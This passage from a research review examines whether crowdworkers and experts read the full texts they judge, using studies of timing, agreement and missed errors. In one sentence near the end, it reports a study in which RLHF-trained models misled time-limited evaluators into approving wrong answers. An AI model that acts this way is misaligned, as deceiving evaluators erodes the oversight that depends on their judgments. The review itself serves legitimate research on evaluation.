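The cutoff may also have rejected the work of a few people who did read. Someone who had already scored another summary on the same topic could skip the references and read 100 new words in 25 seconds at average speed. Still, most of the rejected work was probably careless, given the rows of identical 10s.

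Gillick and Liu had to reject more tasks when they paid ten cents instead of seven, perhaps because the higher rate attracted people who were mainly interested in the money. They also told workers that they would reject scores far from other workers' averages, which gave people a reason to choose a middling score whether or not they had read the text.

### Crowdworkers who agree with each other but not with experts

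Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, made a similar comparison but showed everyone the source article. They collected summaries of 100 news articles from 16 systems, and had five crowdworkers and three experts score each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- coherence: whether the sentences form an organised whole
- consistency: whether the article supports every statement
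- fluency: whether the individual sentences are well written
- relevance: whether the summary contains the important information and little else

Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarization, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it. Each crowdworker had at least 10,000 approved tasks and earned about $12 an hour. Both groups followed the same instructions and saw the article with five summaries at a time.

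Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 among the crowdworkers and 0.41 among the experts. The experts then reviewed scores that differed by more than two points, this time with their colleagues' scores visible, and their alpha rose to 0.71. Other researchers have since copied this procedure. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), a second round with discussion raised average agreement among three experienced raters from 0.70 to 0.86. High agreement among experts therefore comes partly from letting them confer, which crowdworkers rarely get to do.

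When Fabbri and colleagues averaged the scores within each group, the correlation between crowdworkers and experts was close to 0. Random error can't explain a result this low. If alpha is roughly the reliability of one person's score, then the reliability of an average over m people is

$$\rho_m = \frac{m\alpha}{1 + (m-1)\alpha}$$

This gives 0.83 for five crowdworkers and 0.88 for three experts. If both groups had judged the same thing, their averages would correlate at about 0.85, the square root of the product of the two numbers. With the experts' first-round alpha, the expected correlation would still be about 0.75.

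The crowdworkers were not clicking at random, because random scores would give an alpha near 0. They were responding to something in the texts, but not to what the experts responded to. It might have been the overall impression a summary makes, its length or just its first sentence. People who all read the same small part of a text can agree quite well.

The table shows how experts and crowdworkers differed in judging three summaries of a story about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover. Each cell gives the experts' average score, then the crowdworkers'.

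| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written and accurate | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 |
| Unclear pronouns and a false statement | 2.7 / 3.2 | 2.0 / 3.4 | 4.7 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 4.0 |
| Accurate, but repeats words | 3.3 / 3.0 | 5.0 / 3.2 | 1.7 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 3.2 |

The second summary, which is only 58 words long, claims that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". A reader hardly needs the article to see that something is wrong there, yet crowdworkers gave the summary almost the same consistency score as the accurate one. This looks like shallow reading, although some workers may have noticed the mistake and not known which score to lower. They did give their lowest fluency score of the three to the third summary, which contains the words "camera camera camera". Fabbri and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate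 the problem, so the examples may not be typical.

### Did the crowdworkers skip the article?

Crowdworkers in SummEval had much more reason to skip the article than the summaries. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest article has 540 words and the longest summary 133. An article and its five summaries therefore total at most about 1,200 words, which takes about five minutes at average reading speed. Fabbri and colleagues don't report how long people took.

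Comparing agreement across the four dimensions is a rough test of whether crowdworkers disagreed with experts mainly because they had skipped the article. Judging consistency and relevance requires the article, while judging fluency and coherence requires only the summary, so the two groups should agree better on fluency and coherence if skipping was the main cause. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports alpha separately for each dimension. Agreement between crowdworkers and experts was low on all four but, contrary to this prediction, was highest on relevance, at 0.25.

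This is evidence, though not decisive, that the skipped article isn't the whole explanation. Experts gave most systems an average fluency score above 4.7 out of 5, and when nearly all summaries get the same score, there is little variation to agree about. If crowdworkers skimmed the summaries too, they could have misjudged all four dimensions.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also found that agreement among crowdworkers was almost the same for every dimension (0.48 to 0.51), while among experts it ranged from 0.40 for relevance to 0.80 for consistency. They take this uniformity as a sign that the crowdworkers understood the task less well. But crowdworkers agreed with each other more about relevance than the experts did, even after the experts had conferred.

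Cong and colleagues had language models score the same summaries. Each model processed the full article, whereas a person might stop halfway. The researchers estimated each summary's quality with a statistical model that allows for differences in raters' strictness. The estimates from seven larger language models correlated at 0.41 with those from all eight human raters, and at 0.69 with those from the experts alone. Adding five raters normally makes an average more reliable, so the crowdworkers' scores must have diluted something the experts and the models had in common. That may have been a full reading of the text or a similar interpretation of the criteria. The latter is possible because the models' instructions included SummEval's definitions.

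### Screening for better crowdworkers

If the problem is that some crowdworkers are careless, selecting better ones should solve it. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) screened 200 experienced Mechanical Turk workers. After some training, each worker read three articles and answered six yes-or-no questions about a summary of each, such as whether it was grammatical and whether the article supported it. The researchers compared these answers with their own. The last article also contained an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

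Of the 200 workers, 62 failed the attention check, which was a highlighted instruction. Almost twice as many, 112, passed it but gave at least two answers that the researchers considered wrong. However, a highlighted instruction catches only the least attentive people, because skimmers tend to notice whatever stands out. The remaining 26 workers qualified for the next test, which involved scoring 40 summaries of ten articles, and 12 finished it.

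The screening found workers who agreed with each other. Eight of the 12 completed a further task, judging how much information a summary shared with a reference summary. Their alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.08 for 276 unscreened workers.

The screened workers showed no sign of matching experts. On a random sample of 50 questions from this task, their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with the experts' scores. Zhang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −0.61 to 0.65 and conclude that it is too wide to settle the question. A standard formula gives that interval for ten items. For 50 independent items, it gives about −0.25 to 0.31, which would rule out a strong correlation. It is unclear which interval is right. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached a correlation of 0.83 with the experts on the same sample.

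Zhang and colleagues also recorded how long people took. One of the 12 screened workers usually submitted scores in less time than the researchers estimated was needed to read the article, and agreed poorly with the others. Removing this worker raised alpha in the 40-summary test from 0.40 to 0.45. But the estimate assumed a speed of 130 words a minute. Someone reading at Brysbaert's average would finish in 55% of the estimated time, so submitting early doesn't prove that the worker skipped anything.

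From the 276 unscreened workers, the researchers selected the 25 who had completed at least three tasks and taken longer than the estimated reading time. The estimate assumed slow reading, so these workers had plenty of time to read everything, yet their alpha was almost the same as the whole group's. If haste were the main reason for the disagreement, their alpha should have been higher. However, 25 is a small group, and some of them may have left the page open while doing something else.

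### False alarms about hotels

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, provide the best recent evidence that crowdworkers skim the source. They asked 124 Prolific workers to compare short advertising lines for hotels, written by a language model, with the longer descriptions the model had worked from, and to mark any words the description did not support. Only 24% passed the attention checks, one of which included a line praising a Dubai hotel for its views across the Hudson River.

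In-house experts then reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. Such false alarms were more common when the hotel description was longer. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a statement as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the description. Partial reading would have this effect, since a person who stops halfway through a description will think that details from the second half are made up. But long descriptions also make it harder for careful readers to find a detail, and the researchers had no record of what workers read.

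The passages that two workers marked overlapped more for the longer descriptions (0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for the shorter ones (0.28), so agreement between workers did not reveal the problem.

Success on attention checks varies with the task. In an earlier dataset of hotel summaries that Schmidtová and colleagues also used, people only had to say whether a line contained an error, and about two thirds passed, similar to the 69% in Zhang and colleagues' screening. Results on the same task also vary with the type of worker. In *LongEval* (2023), Mechanical Turk workers correctly judged whether a summary contained a planted error 62% of the time, compared with 90% for freelancers with professional writing experience.

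### Other reasons for the gap

Gillick and Liu's workers never saw the ten news articles, and the instructions didn't mention them. They judged content from two 100-word reference summaries, so even a worker who read everything on the screen couldn't tell whether a fact missing from both was important or true. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that researchers know little about how reference summaries affect people's judgments. The missing articles may explain part of Gillick and Liu's result, but not the gap in SummEval, where everyone could read the source.

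The experts are also an imperfect standard. In the TAC data, the same expert scored both summaries in each of 226 identical pairs. The two overall scores matched in only 119 pairs (53%), differed by one point in 92, and differed by two points in the other 15. This inconsistency limits how closely anyone could match an individual expert score, but it is too small to explain why system F moved from sixth place to first once Gillick and Liu averaged over 44 topics.

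Experts may not read everything either. For *Summarization from Leaderboards to Practice* (2023), three experienced summarization researchers rated the readability of some human-written summaries. For summaries of scientific papers, one gave an average of 2.5 and the others 3.8 and 3.9. They said afterwards that they had read as if they would have to explain in their own words what the text was about. According to the paper, reading for the gist in this way is probably not enough to compare the content of two summaries.

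Experts and crowdworkers may also attach different meanings to the same words. "Coherence" and "consistency" are technical terms in summarization research, and someone outside the field might well use either for a text that makes sense. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers let their overall opinion of a summary influence all four scores. In Gillick and Liu's study, people rating "overall quality" could decide for themselves how to weigh content against style, so someone who read system F's summaries in full could still prefer them.

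Crowdworkers come much closer to experts when the question is narrower. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (Shapira, Gabay and colleagues, 2019) adapted the Pyramid method, in which experts list the facts in several reference summaries and check how many appear in the summary under evaluation. In the new version, a Mechanical Turk worker read a 250-word summary and said whether each of 16 facts could be inferred from it. Five workers checked each fact, and their majority answer counted.

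The crowdworkers' scores for whole systems correlated with the original expert Pyramid scores at 0.81 and 0.74 on two datasets. When experts gave each summary a single score for how well it answered the question, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.60. Shapira and colleagues removed workers who often disagreed with the rest, but the result shows that Mechanical Turk workers can judge content much as experts do.

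It doesn't show why they usually don't. Asking about 16 facts removes the ambiguity of "quality", but it also makes people search the whole summary, so the improvement could come from either effect.

### Disagreement as a real difference in preference

Jørgensen and Søgaard (2021), in *Evaluation of Summarization Systems across Gender, Age, and Race*, argue that lay people's opinions of summaries vary because of social differences, and that researchers should study this variation rather than remove it. They reject the view that such variation makes lay people unfit to judge summaries, and cite Gillick and Liu as an example of that view.

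Researchers had Mechanical Turk workers choose between two summaries of short Wikipedia biographies, one by TextRank, a system from 2004, and one by MatchSum, a 2020 system that scores much higher on the usual automatic measures. Women over 30 and men of all ages preferred MatchSum, by margins of 11 to 19 percentage points. Women under 30 preferred TextRank by 48% to 45%, and black participants under 30 preferred it by 49% to 43%. The researchers report both results as statistically significant.

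The biographies had at most five sentences and the summaries two or three, so incomplete reading is a less likely explanation here than in studies with long texts. The researchers also discarded answers given more than one standard deviation faster than the average time, but that rule can be very lenient. If the average were 60 seconds and the standard deviation 45, it would exclude only answers given in under 15 seconds.

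Some groups were very small, as Jørgensen and Søgaard acknowledge. For instance, only 3.5% of ratings came from Asian participants. One table gives identical percentages for white participants under and over 30, which may be a copying error. Because no experts took part, the study can't show that demographic differences cause crowdworkers and experts to disagree.

In SummEval, crowdworkers agreed with each other much more than with the experts, so differences among crowdworkers probably don't explain the gap. A preference that most lay people share and experts don't could explain it. If so, someone building a summarizer for the public might do better to follow the crowdworkers. But crowdworkers also differed from experts on consistency, and the argument doesn't apply there, because whether an article supports a summary's statements isn't a matter of preference.

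Preferences for summaries may depend on how people read. According to Jørgensen and Søgaard's analysis, young women and young black participants tended to prefer TextRank when its summaries included the first sentence of the biography, which they did about twice as often as MatchSum's. That sentence usually explains who the person is, which anyone might value but is especially useful to someone reading quickly. System F's summaries also consisted of opening sentences.

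### Reading records that could decide

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to record how crowdworkers and experts read the same summaries and sources, as well as how long they took. The table shows the results expected under each explanation.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers skip text | They miss errors mainly in passages they didn't read, or when they didn't read the part of the source that exposes the error |
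| Crowdworkers lack the source | The gap shrinks when they can see the source, but only among those who read it |
| "Quality" means different things | The gap remains when both groups read the same passages equally closely, but shrinks with narrower questions |
| Preferences differ | The gap remains with equal reading and clear questions, and people make the same choices when they see a pair again |

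Mouse-reveal tracking would be precise enough to show whether workers miss errors because they stop reading too early. Researchers could plant one error near the end of a summary and another that only a late paragraph of the article contradicts. A worker who misses an error without uncovering the relevant words did not read far enough, while one who misses it after uncovering them may have misunderstood the words or the task. A webcam could show only roughly how long each person looked at the article.

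If crowdworkers who read more also agree more with experts, the reason may be that conscientious people do both. To test whether reading more brings crowdworkers' scores closer to experts', researchers could require a random half of the crowdworkers and a random half of the experts to uncover the whole article before scoring. The other participants would show whether experts read more than crowdworkers when neither is required to.

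Zhang and colleagues logged when workers assigned each score and have released their data, so anyone could check whether workers who spent longer before their first score gave scores closer to the experts'. The answer would be rough, because experts scored only 50 questions.

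## Crowdworkers and experts judging stories, books and long answers

If crowdworkers disagree with experts because they skip text, they should disagree more on longer texts, where there is more to skip. The evidence so far can't confirm this, because researchers have mostly compared the two groups on short texts and tend to hire only experts for long summaries, answers and research reports. But the researchers' records of working time show that some judges finished too quickly to have read everything.

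### Stories rated by teachers and by Mechanical Turk workers

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) asked crowdworkers and English teachers to rate 200 stories by Reddit users and 200 by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The researchers cut every story to at most 150 words, which left an average length of about 135. Three judges scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the writing prompt and how enjoyable it was.

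The three teachers had a degree or certificate in teaching English to speakers of other languages. The workers lived in English-speaking countries and had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90%. The table shows average scores, with the human stories first and the GPT-2 stories second. The first row has ranges because new workers rated the human stories on each of three days.

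| Judges | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw one story at a time | 3.92 to 4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 / 3.44 |
| Workers who saw both stories together | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 |

Workers who saw one story at a time barely distinguished the human stories from GPT-2's, even though GPT-2's often drifted away from the prompt. Comparing them with the teachers was unfair, so this result may not be due to careless reading. Each worker saw only one kind of story, while the same three teachers rated the human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later. The teachers also said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, and most workers rated only one or two.

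Workers did much better when they saw both stories for a prompt together. They scored the human stories 0.79 points higher for relevance and 0.44 points higher for coherence, which are 62% and 68% of the differences in the teachers' scores. These workers had twice as much to read in each task and earned less per story (35 cents for two, rather than 20 cents for one). At this length, being able to compare stories evidently helped more than the extra reading hurt.

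The teachers did not always agree with each other either. For the coherence of human stories, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14, the same as the workers' on the first day. They agreed much more than the workers only on the relevance of GPT-2's stories (0.54 against 0.10). Two teachers later re-rated 60 stories they had strongly disagreed on. In about 20% of cases, one of them no longer agreed with their own earlier score, which Karpinska and colleagues attribute to honest lapses of judgment.

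### How long the workers took

Mechanical Turk records the time from when a worker accepts a task to when they submit it. This overstates working time if the worker accepts several tasks at once and does them in sequence. Suppose someone accepts five story tasks at noon and spends 20 seconds on each. The platform records 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds, an average of 60.

Karpinska and colleagues corrected for this by measuring the time between one submission and the next, which gives 20 seconds for each story in the example. The correction was large for some workers. One averaged 360 seconds per story according to the platform, but 22 seconds after the correction, with a median of 13. A typical task had therefore been waiting while the worker did about 15 others.

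An average reader needs 34 seconds to read a 135-word story. Reading it in 13 seconds requires a speed of about 620 words a minute, even with no time spent reading the prompt or choosing four scores.

The researchers then removed the ratings of all workers whose median time was under 40 seconds. This removed 42% of the ratings on average, and from 20% to 72% in individual experiments. Requiring workers to have a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks made little difference, as the filter still removed 35%.

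This cutoff is much stricter than Gillick and Liu's 25 seconds for about 300 words, and it probably caught some people who had read the story. Someone who reads 300 words a minute would finish the story in 27 seconds and have 13 seconds left to score it. The correction can also make careful workers look careless, because a worker who reads ten stories in ten tabs and then submits all the scores within a minute has a median gap of only a few seconds. Karpinska and colleagues say workers typically accept several tasks, wait, and submit them in quick succession. The logs don't record whether workers read the stories while they waited.

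One long break can raise an average enough to hide many hurried tasks. Even after the correction, workers averaged 135 seconds per human story on the first day, almost twice the teachers' 70. Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that the workers had read more carefully.

Karpinska and colleagues report how removing the fast workers changed the scores for human stories on the second day, when agreement was worst. Average coherence rose from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38, but relevance and enjoyment hardly changed. If the filter removed 42% of ratings that day, the fast workers' coherence scores must have averaged about 3.35, not far from the 3 expected from picking numbers at random. The researchers don't report whether the slower workers could tell human stories from GPT-2's when they saw one at a time, which would be the more important test.

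The teachers spent longer on GPT-2's stories than on the human ones (87 seconds against 70). They did not know that a machine had written GPT-2's stories, and spent time trying to work out what the author meant. Crowdworkers spent less time on average on GPT-2's stories (92 seconds against 135), but different people rated the two sets of stories, and breaks affect both averages.

### Long summaries judged whole or in pieces

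Researchers often don't ask people to judge long texts. *LongEval* surveyed 162 papers on summaries averaging at least 150 words, published between 2018 and 2022. Only 44 of them had people judge long summaries. Of those, 37 asked for a judgment of the whole summary and six asked about smaller parts, such as sentences. Only 12 papers reported how well their judges agreed, although 33 used more than one judge per summary.

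*LongEval* then compared the two approaches on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. In one, experts scored the whole summary for how faithful it was to the source. In the other, they marked each clause or similar unit as correct or incorrect, and the score was the share of correct units. The experts were freelancers with relevant experience, such as professional editing or reading research papers.

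Scores from three experts varied much less when they judged unit by unit. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. It would be natural to conclude that judging each unit makes people read more closely, but averaging many answers also reduces variation by itself. If a person marks each of *n* units as correct with probability *p*, without reading anything, the standard deviation of their score is

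$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The experts' narrower spread of scores isn't evidence that they read more than people who score whole summaries. The story summaries average 227 words, which is about 23 units if each has ten words. People who marked units at random, with an 80% chance of marking each one correct, would have a standard deviation of about 8 points, similar to the experts'. For the stories, the whole-summary scores also came from different people in an earlier study. The experts were clearly not guessing, since they spotted planted errors with 93% accuracy in a separate test.

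Unit-by-unit judging takes more work, so *LongEval* also tested basing each expert's score on only half of the units. The summaries ranked in nearly the same order as when all units were used, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The standard deviation between experts rose by 30 to 40%, about as much as expected from halving the number of answers.

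This doesn't mean that people can read half of a summary and judge it just as well. The experts had judged every unit, and the researchers discarded half of the answers afterwards. They also drew a different random half for each expert, whereas people who stop early all miss the end. If a summary has one false unit, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of three random halves includes it, but three people who all stop halfway will miss it if it is in the second half.

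The source takes longer to read than the summary. The stories average 5,194 words and take about 22 minutes to read. In the planted-error test, experts took a median of 41 seconds per unit overall and about 116 seconds for each of the first five. An expert could have read the whole story once at the start without much effect on these medians, so they don't show whether experts read it all. Three of five experts who answered a questionnaire said that reading the whole source was necessary. One had tried skimming and decided it was easier to read everything first. Nearly all of them also searched the source for keywords, especially when a statement looked wrong.

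### What experts and crowdworkers notice in long answers

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields to compare pairs of answers to questions from Reddit. Each expert had at least a bachelor's degree in the field and had worked in it. The experts chose the better answer and wrote a paragraph explaining why, which they said took 15 to 30 minutes per question.

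Reading can have taken only a small part of that time. Human answers were longest on history questions, where they averaged 356 words. Two answers of that length take three minutes to read, which leaves at least 12 minutes for re-reading, checking facts and writing. The experts earned $3.25 per question, or $6.50 to $13 an hour, so they had little financial reason to take so long.

The researchers compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 comments by crowdworkers from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and crowdworkers in 20. Experts gave completeness as a deciding reason 12 times and crowdworkers 6 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Crowdworkers more often based their choice on whether an answer was concise or gave specific details. Ease of understanding mattered equally to both groups and was the most common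 deciding reason.

People who only skim would probably prefer short answers and overlook what is missing from long ones. But people without expertise would do the same even if they read every word, because noticing an omission takes knowledge of the subject. The two groups also commented on different questions and answers. The experts had to explain themselves but the crowdworkers did not, and the experts wrote about three times as much, which gave them room for more reasons.

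Experts agreed most in history, the field with the longest answers. Fleiss' kappa, which like alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, was 0.65 in history and between 0.40 and 0.52 in the other three fields with more than one expert. So longer answers don't always lead to more disagreement. But the history experts' choices may have been easier, since they preferred the human answer to the model's about three quarters of the time.

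### Judges who had already read the book

Whole books are too long to read just for an annotation task, so for *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who said they had already read one or more recent novels for pleasure. The researchers split language models' summaries of 26 books into 3,158 claims. For each claim, the annotators decided whether it was faithful to the book, explained their answer and looked for a supporting quotation.

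The books averaged about 121,000 tokens, or roughly 91,000 words at the usual rate of three words to four tokens. Reading one takes almost six and a half hours at 238 words a minute. The annotators did not have to reread the books, but judging five summaries of a book still took them about 11 hours on average. They received $200 per book, so the whole dataset cost about $5,200, or $1.65 per claim.

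Each book had about 121 claims, so annotators averaged five and a half minutes per claim. The claims are short, so annotators must have spent most of this time finding evidence and writing. One annotator could often tell immediately whether a claim about a theme was true, but struggled to find a quotation that proved it. Others said that some claims concerned the book as a whole. Half of the false claims that Kim and colleagues analysed could be refuted only by indirect reasoning, such as combining information from several parts of the story.

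Hiring people who know the source removes one reason for incomplete reading, but they may not remember the details. The study also can't show how crowdworkers would compare, because everyone in it had read the book.

### Research reports and long stories in 2026

Research reports written by AI systems are now among the longest texts that people judge. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts, four with a doctorate and one with a master's degree. In each task, which took 45 to 50 minutes on average, they read and ranked three reports answering the same research question.

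At average reading speed, a person can read 10,700 to 11,900 words in that time, or up to about 4,000 words per report. If the reports were longer, the experts must have read unusually fast or skipped some of the text. They also needed time to think and choose, even if the reports were shorter.

In other tasks, Hwang and colleagues had the experts flag irrelevant passages, rate how completely each report answered the question, and check the citations for five to eight important claims. These tasks took 90 minutes, including the ranking. The flags also let the researchers check individual judgments. They picked the 20 reports where the experts' overall judgments differed most from an AI judge's, and showed the experts each passage on which the two had disagreed, with the AI's reasoning where available. The experts stood by their own answer in only 15 to 17% of cases, and otherwise switched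 or called the difference subjective. They may have read those passages too quickly the first time, or the AI's explanation may have persuaded them.

Two experts ranked a pair of reports the same way 55% of the time, if cases where only one of them called a tie count as disagreements. The paper reports that agreement rises to 82.9% when those cases get half credit, but half credit could raise it to at most 77.5%. The 82.9% figure would make sense if those cases got full credit, which would mean the experts preferred opposite reports in about 17% of pairs.

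Agreement was also higher when the experts compared the two systems that differed most in quality (73%) than when they compared the two best (55%). Low agreement on long reports may therefore mean that the reports were about equally good, rather than that the experts hadn't read them.

Other recent evaluations also break reports into smaller judgments. *DRBench Pro* (2026) had ten annotators with PhD-level training check 12 reports against a list of requirements, making 3,695 judgments, or about 308 per report. In *ReportLogic* (2026), three people compared each pair of reports on several aspects of their logic and received about $28 per pair. At the $31 an hour that Hwang and colleagues' experts earned, that would pay for 54 minutes, though pay shows how much work the researchers expected, not how long people spent.

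The clearest recent sign of incomplete reading comes from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), in which annotators compared 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six dimensions. The fastest annotator took a median of 108 seconds per pair, and the slowest took 418. An average reader would need 252 seconds to read both stories and would not finish the first in 108 seconds.

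The paper defends the ratings of one annotator, apparently the fastest, who had studied English and read professionally. It notes that this person's pace stayed steady throughout, which is evidence against growing fatigue but not against skimming every story. At more than 550 words a minute, including time spent rating, this annotator probably did not read everything closely.

### Implied reading speeds

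Speeds in the table are the number of words divided by the time taken. Cells are empty where there is no suitable figure. For Karpinska and colleagues, the word counts exclude the prompts, the workers' figures for human-written stories are from the first day, and the agreement figures are for coherence. For Kim and colleagues, the word count is a rough estimate that covers only the claims.

| Study and judges | Words to read | Time taken | Words a minute | Agreement |
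|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpinska and colleagues, teachers, human stories | 135 | 70 seconds | 116 | alpha 0.14 |
| Same teachers, GPT-2 stories | 137 | 87 seconds | 94 | alpha 0.17 |
| Workers, human stories | 135 | 135 seconds | 60 | alpha 0.14 |
| Workers, GPT-2 stories | 137 | 92 seconds | 90 | alpha 0.05 |
| One fast worker (median) | 135 | 13 seconds | 621 | |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, fastest annotator | 1,000 | 108 seconds | 556 | |
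| Same study, slowest annotator | 1,000 | 418 seconds | 144 | |
| *LongEval*, experts looking for planted errors | 5,421 with source | 41 seconds per unit | | kappa 0.71 |
| Xu and colleagues, experts | | 15 to 30 minutes | | kappa 0.40 to 0.65 |
| Kim and colleagues, readers of the book | 1,800 | 11 hours | 3 | |
| Hwang and colleagues, ranking only | | 45 to 50 minutes | | 55% |
| Same study, with separate judgments | | 90 minutes | | |

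Only the high speeds are good evidence of how much evaluators read. The workers who averaged 60 words a minute, for example, came from the same pool as those who finished in seconds. The agreement figures use different measures and scales, so we can't tell from them whether agreement falls as texts get longer.

### Whether length widens the gap

None of these studies varied length while keeping everything else the same. Karpinska and colleagues kept all their stories short. Xu and colleagues' history answers were longer than the rest, but they also came from a different field and different experts. *LongEval* changed how much of a summary people judged at a time, not how long it was.

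The closest thing to a comparison on long texts is *LongEval*'s screening test, in which Mechanical Turk workers recognised planted errors far less often than freelancers did. Without the same test on short texts, it is unclear whether length caused the gap. *LongEval* used only experts in its main experiments because earlier studies by Gillick and Liu and by Fabbri and colleagues had found crowdworkers unsuitable. Those poor results, which came from short texts, are one reason there is so little evidence about how crowdworkers judge long ones.

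Karpinska and colleagues had to cut the Reddit stories to fit the 150-word limit, so the longer originals could be used for a better test. Researchers could show crowdworkers and teachers the same stories cut at 150, 500 and 1,000 words, with one contradiction planted near word 100 and another in the last few lines. If people stop early, they should miss the second contradiction more often as the story gets longer, but notice the first about as often. If the crowdworkers' misses at the end rose faster than the teachers', the gap between the two groups would be widening because of differences in how much they read.

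## What limited reading does to the judgment

People who see only a little of a long text get many more questions about it wrong, even when they know what to look for. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) measured this with multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles. The passages average 5,159 tokens, or roughly 3,900 words, and take about 16 minutes to read at a typical speed.

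The researchers recruited 45 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a reading test. In the timed check, a worker first read a question and its four possible answers. The worker then had 40 seconds to skim the passage or search it for keywords, and another 5 seconds to answer after it disappeared. An average reader gets through about 159 words in 40 seconds, or 4% of the passage. In the untimed check, workers from the same pool spent 50 to 60 minutes reading the whole passage and answering 20 questions about it.

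| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Someone guessing at random | 25% |
| One worker, 45 seconds | 48.2% |
| One worker, no time limit | 91.2% |
| Majority of three new workers, no time limit | 93.5% |

The 91.2% figure is slightly too high, because each worker's answer helped decide which answer was correct, and the researchers replaced the work of people who did badly. The three new workers' answers did not help decide the correct answer, but a majority is usually right more often than one person.

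The timed workers probably learned less from the passages than their 48.2% accuracy suggests. If they either knew an answer or picked one of the four at random, they knew about 31% of the answers. They could also rule out implausible options. The best language model that saw only the questions and options got 43.3% right, although its training may have taught it patterns that people wouldn't notice. With practice, the timed workers' accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last.

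Pang and colleagues call a question "hard" if at least three of its five timed workers got it wrong, as happened with 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. The label is unreliable for any single question, because luck alone would make about half of them "hard" even if all were equally difficult. But the hard questions seem more difficult on average, since the majority answer from new untimed workers was right for 89.1% of them, compared with 97.0% of the others.

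The gap between timed and untimed workers is not a good estimate of how much skimming reduces accuracy in general. The question writers earned a bonus for clear questions that most timed workers got wrong, so they had a reason to make skimmers fail. But the timed workers knew the question before they saw the passage, while someone checking a chatbot response for mistakes doesn't know which sentence is false, so they have nothing to search for.

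In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that evaluators working under a time limit approved more wrong answers from models after the models were trained on human approval.

### Errors that people may read and still miss

Annotators can also miss errors in sentences they have read. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a response's style affects which errors people notice. They had language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious, or to use complex or simple language.

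Crowdworkers then marked whether each response contained various kinds of error. The researchers checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

| Style of response | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
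| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The researchers found almost the most factual errors in assertive responses, but crowdworkers reported the fewest there. Complex language made little difference to factual errors but seems to have made repetition harder for crowdworkers to notice. The researchers found repetition in 15.2% of the complex responses, and crowdworkers found it in only 3.2%. Without a style instruction, the figures were much closer, at 5.1% and 3.2%.

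The researchers' rates are rough, because 300 responses in five styles is only about 60 per style. The crowdworkers' rates understate what individuals noticed, because Hosking and colleagues combined about four judgments of each response. They counted an error if most annotators had marked it, and half an error if the annotators were evenly split. If each annotator independently noticed 30% of the errors, the combined rate would be about 22%.

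The study didn't record how much of each response people read, but their pay suggests roughly how long they took. Crowdworkers received £0.60 for checking a pair of responses and earned a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, they were supposed to read the prompt and both responses, answer questions about each kind of error, and look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. They could have read short responses in full, but they had little time to look anything up. They may therefore have missed many of the factual errors because they believed what they read.

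Missed repetition is better evidence of shallow reading, because people don't need outside knowledge to notice that a response repeats itself. They do have to read both passages, so a person who stops halfway will miss any repetition in the second half.

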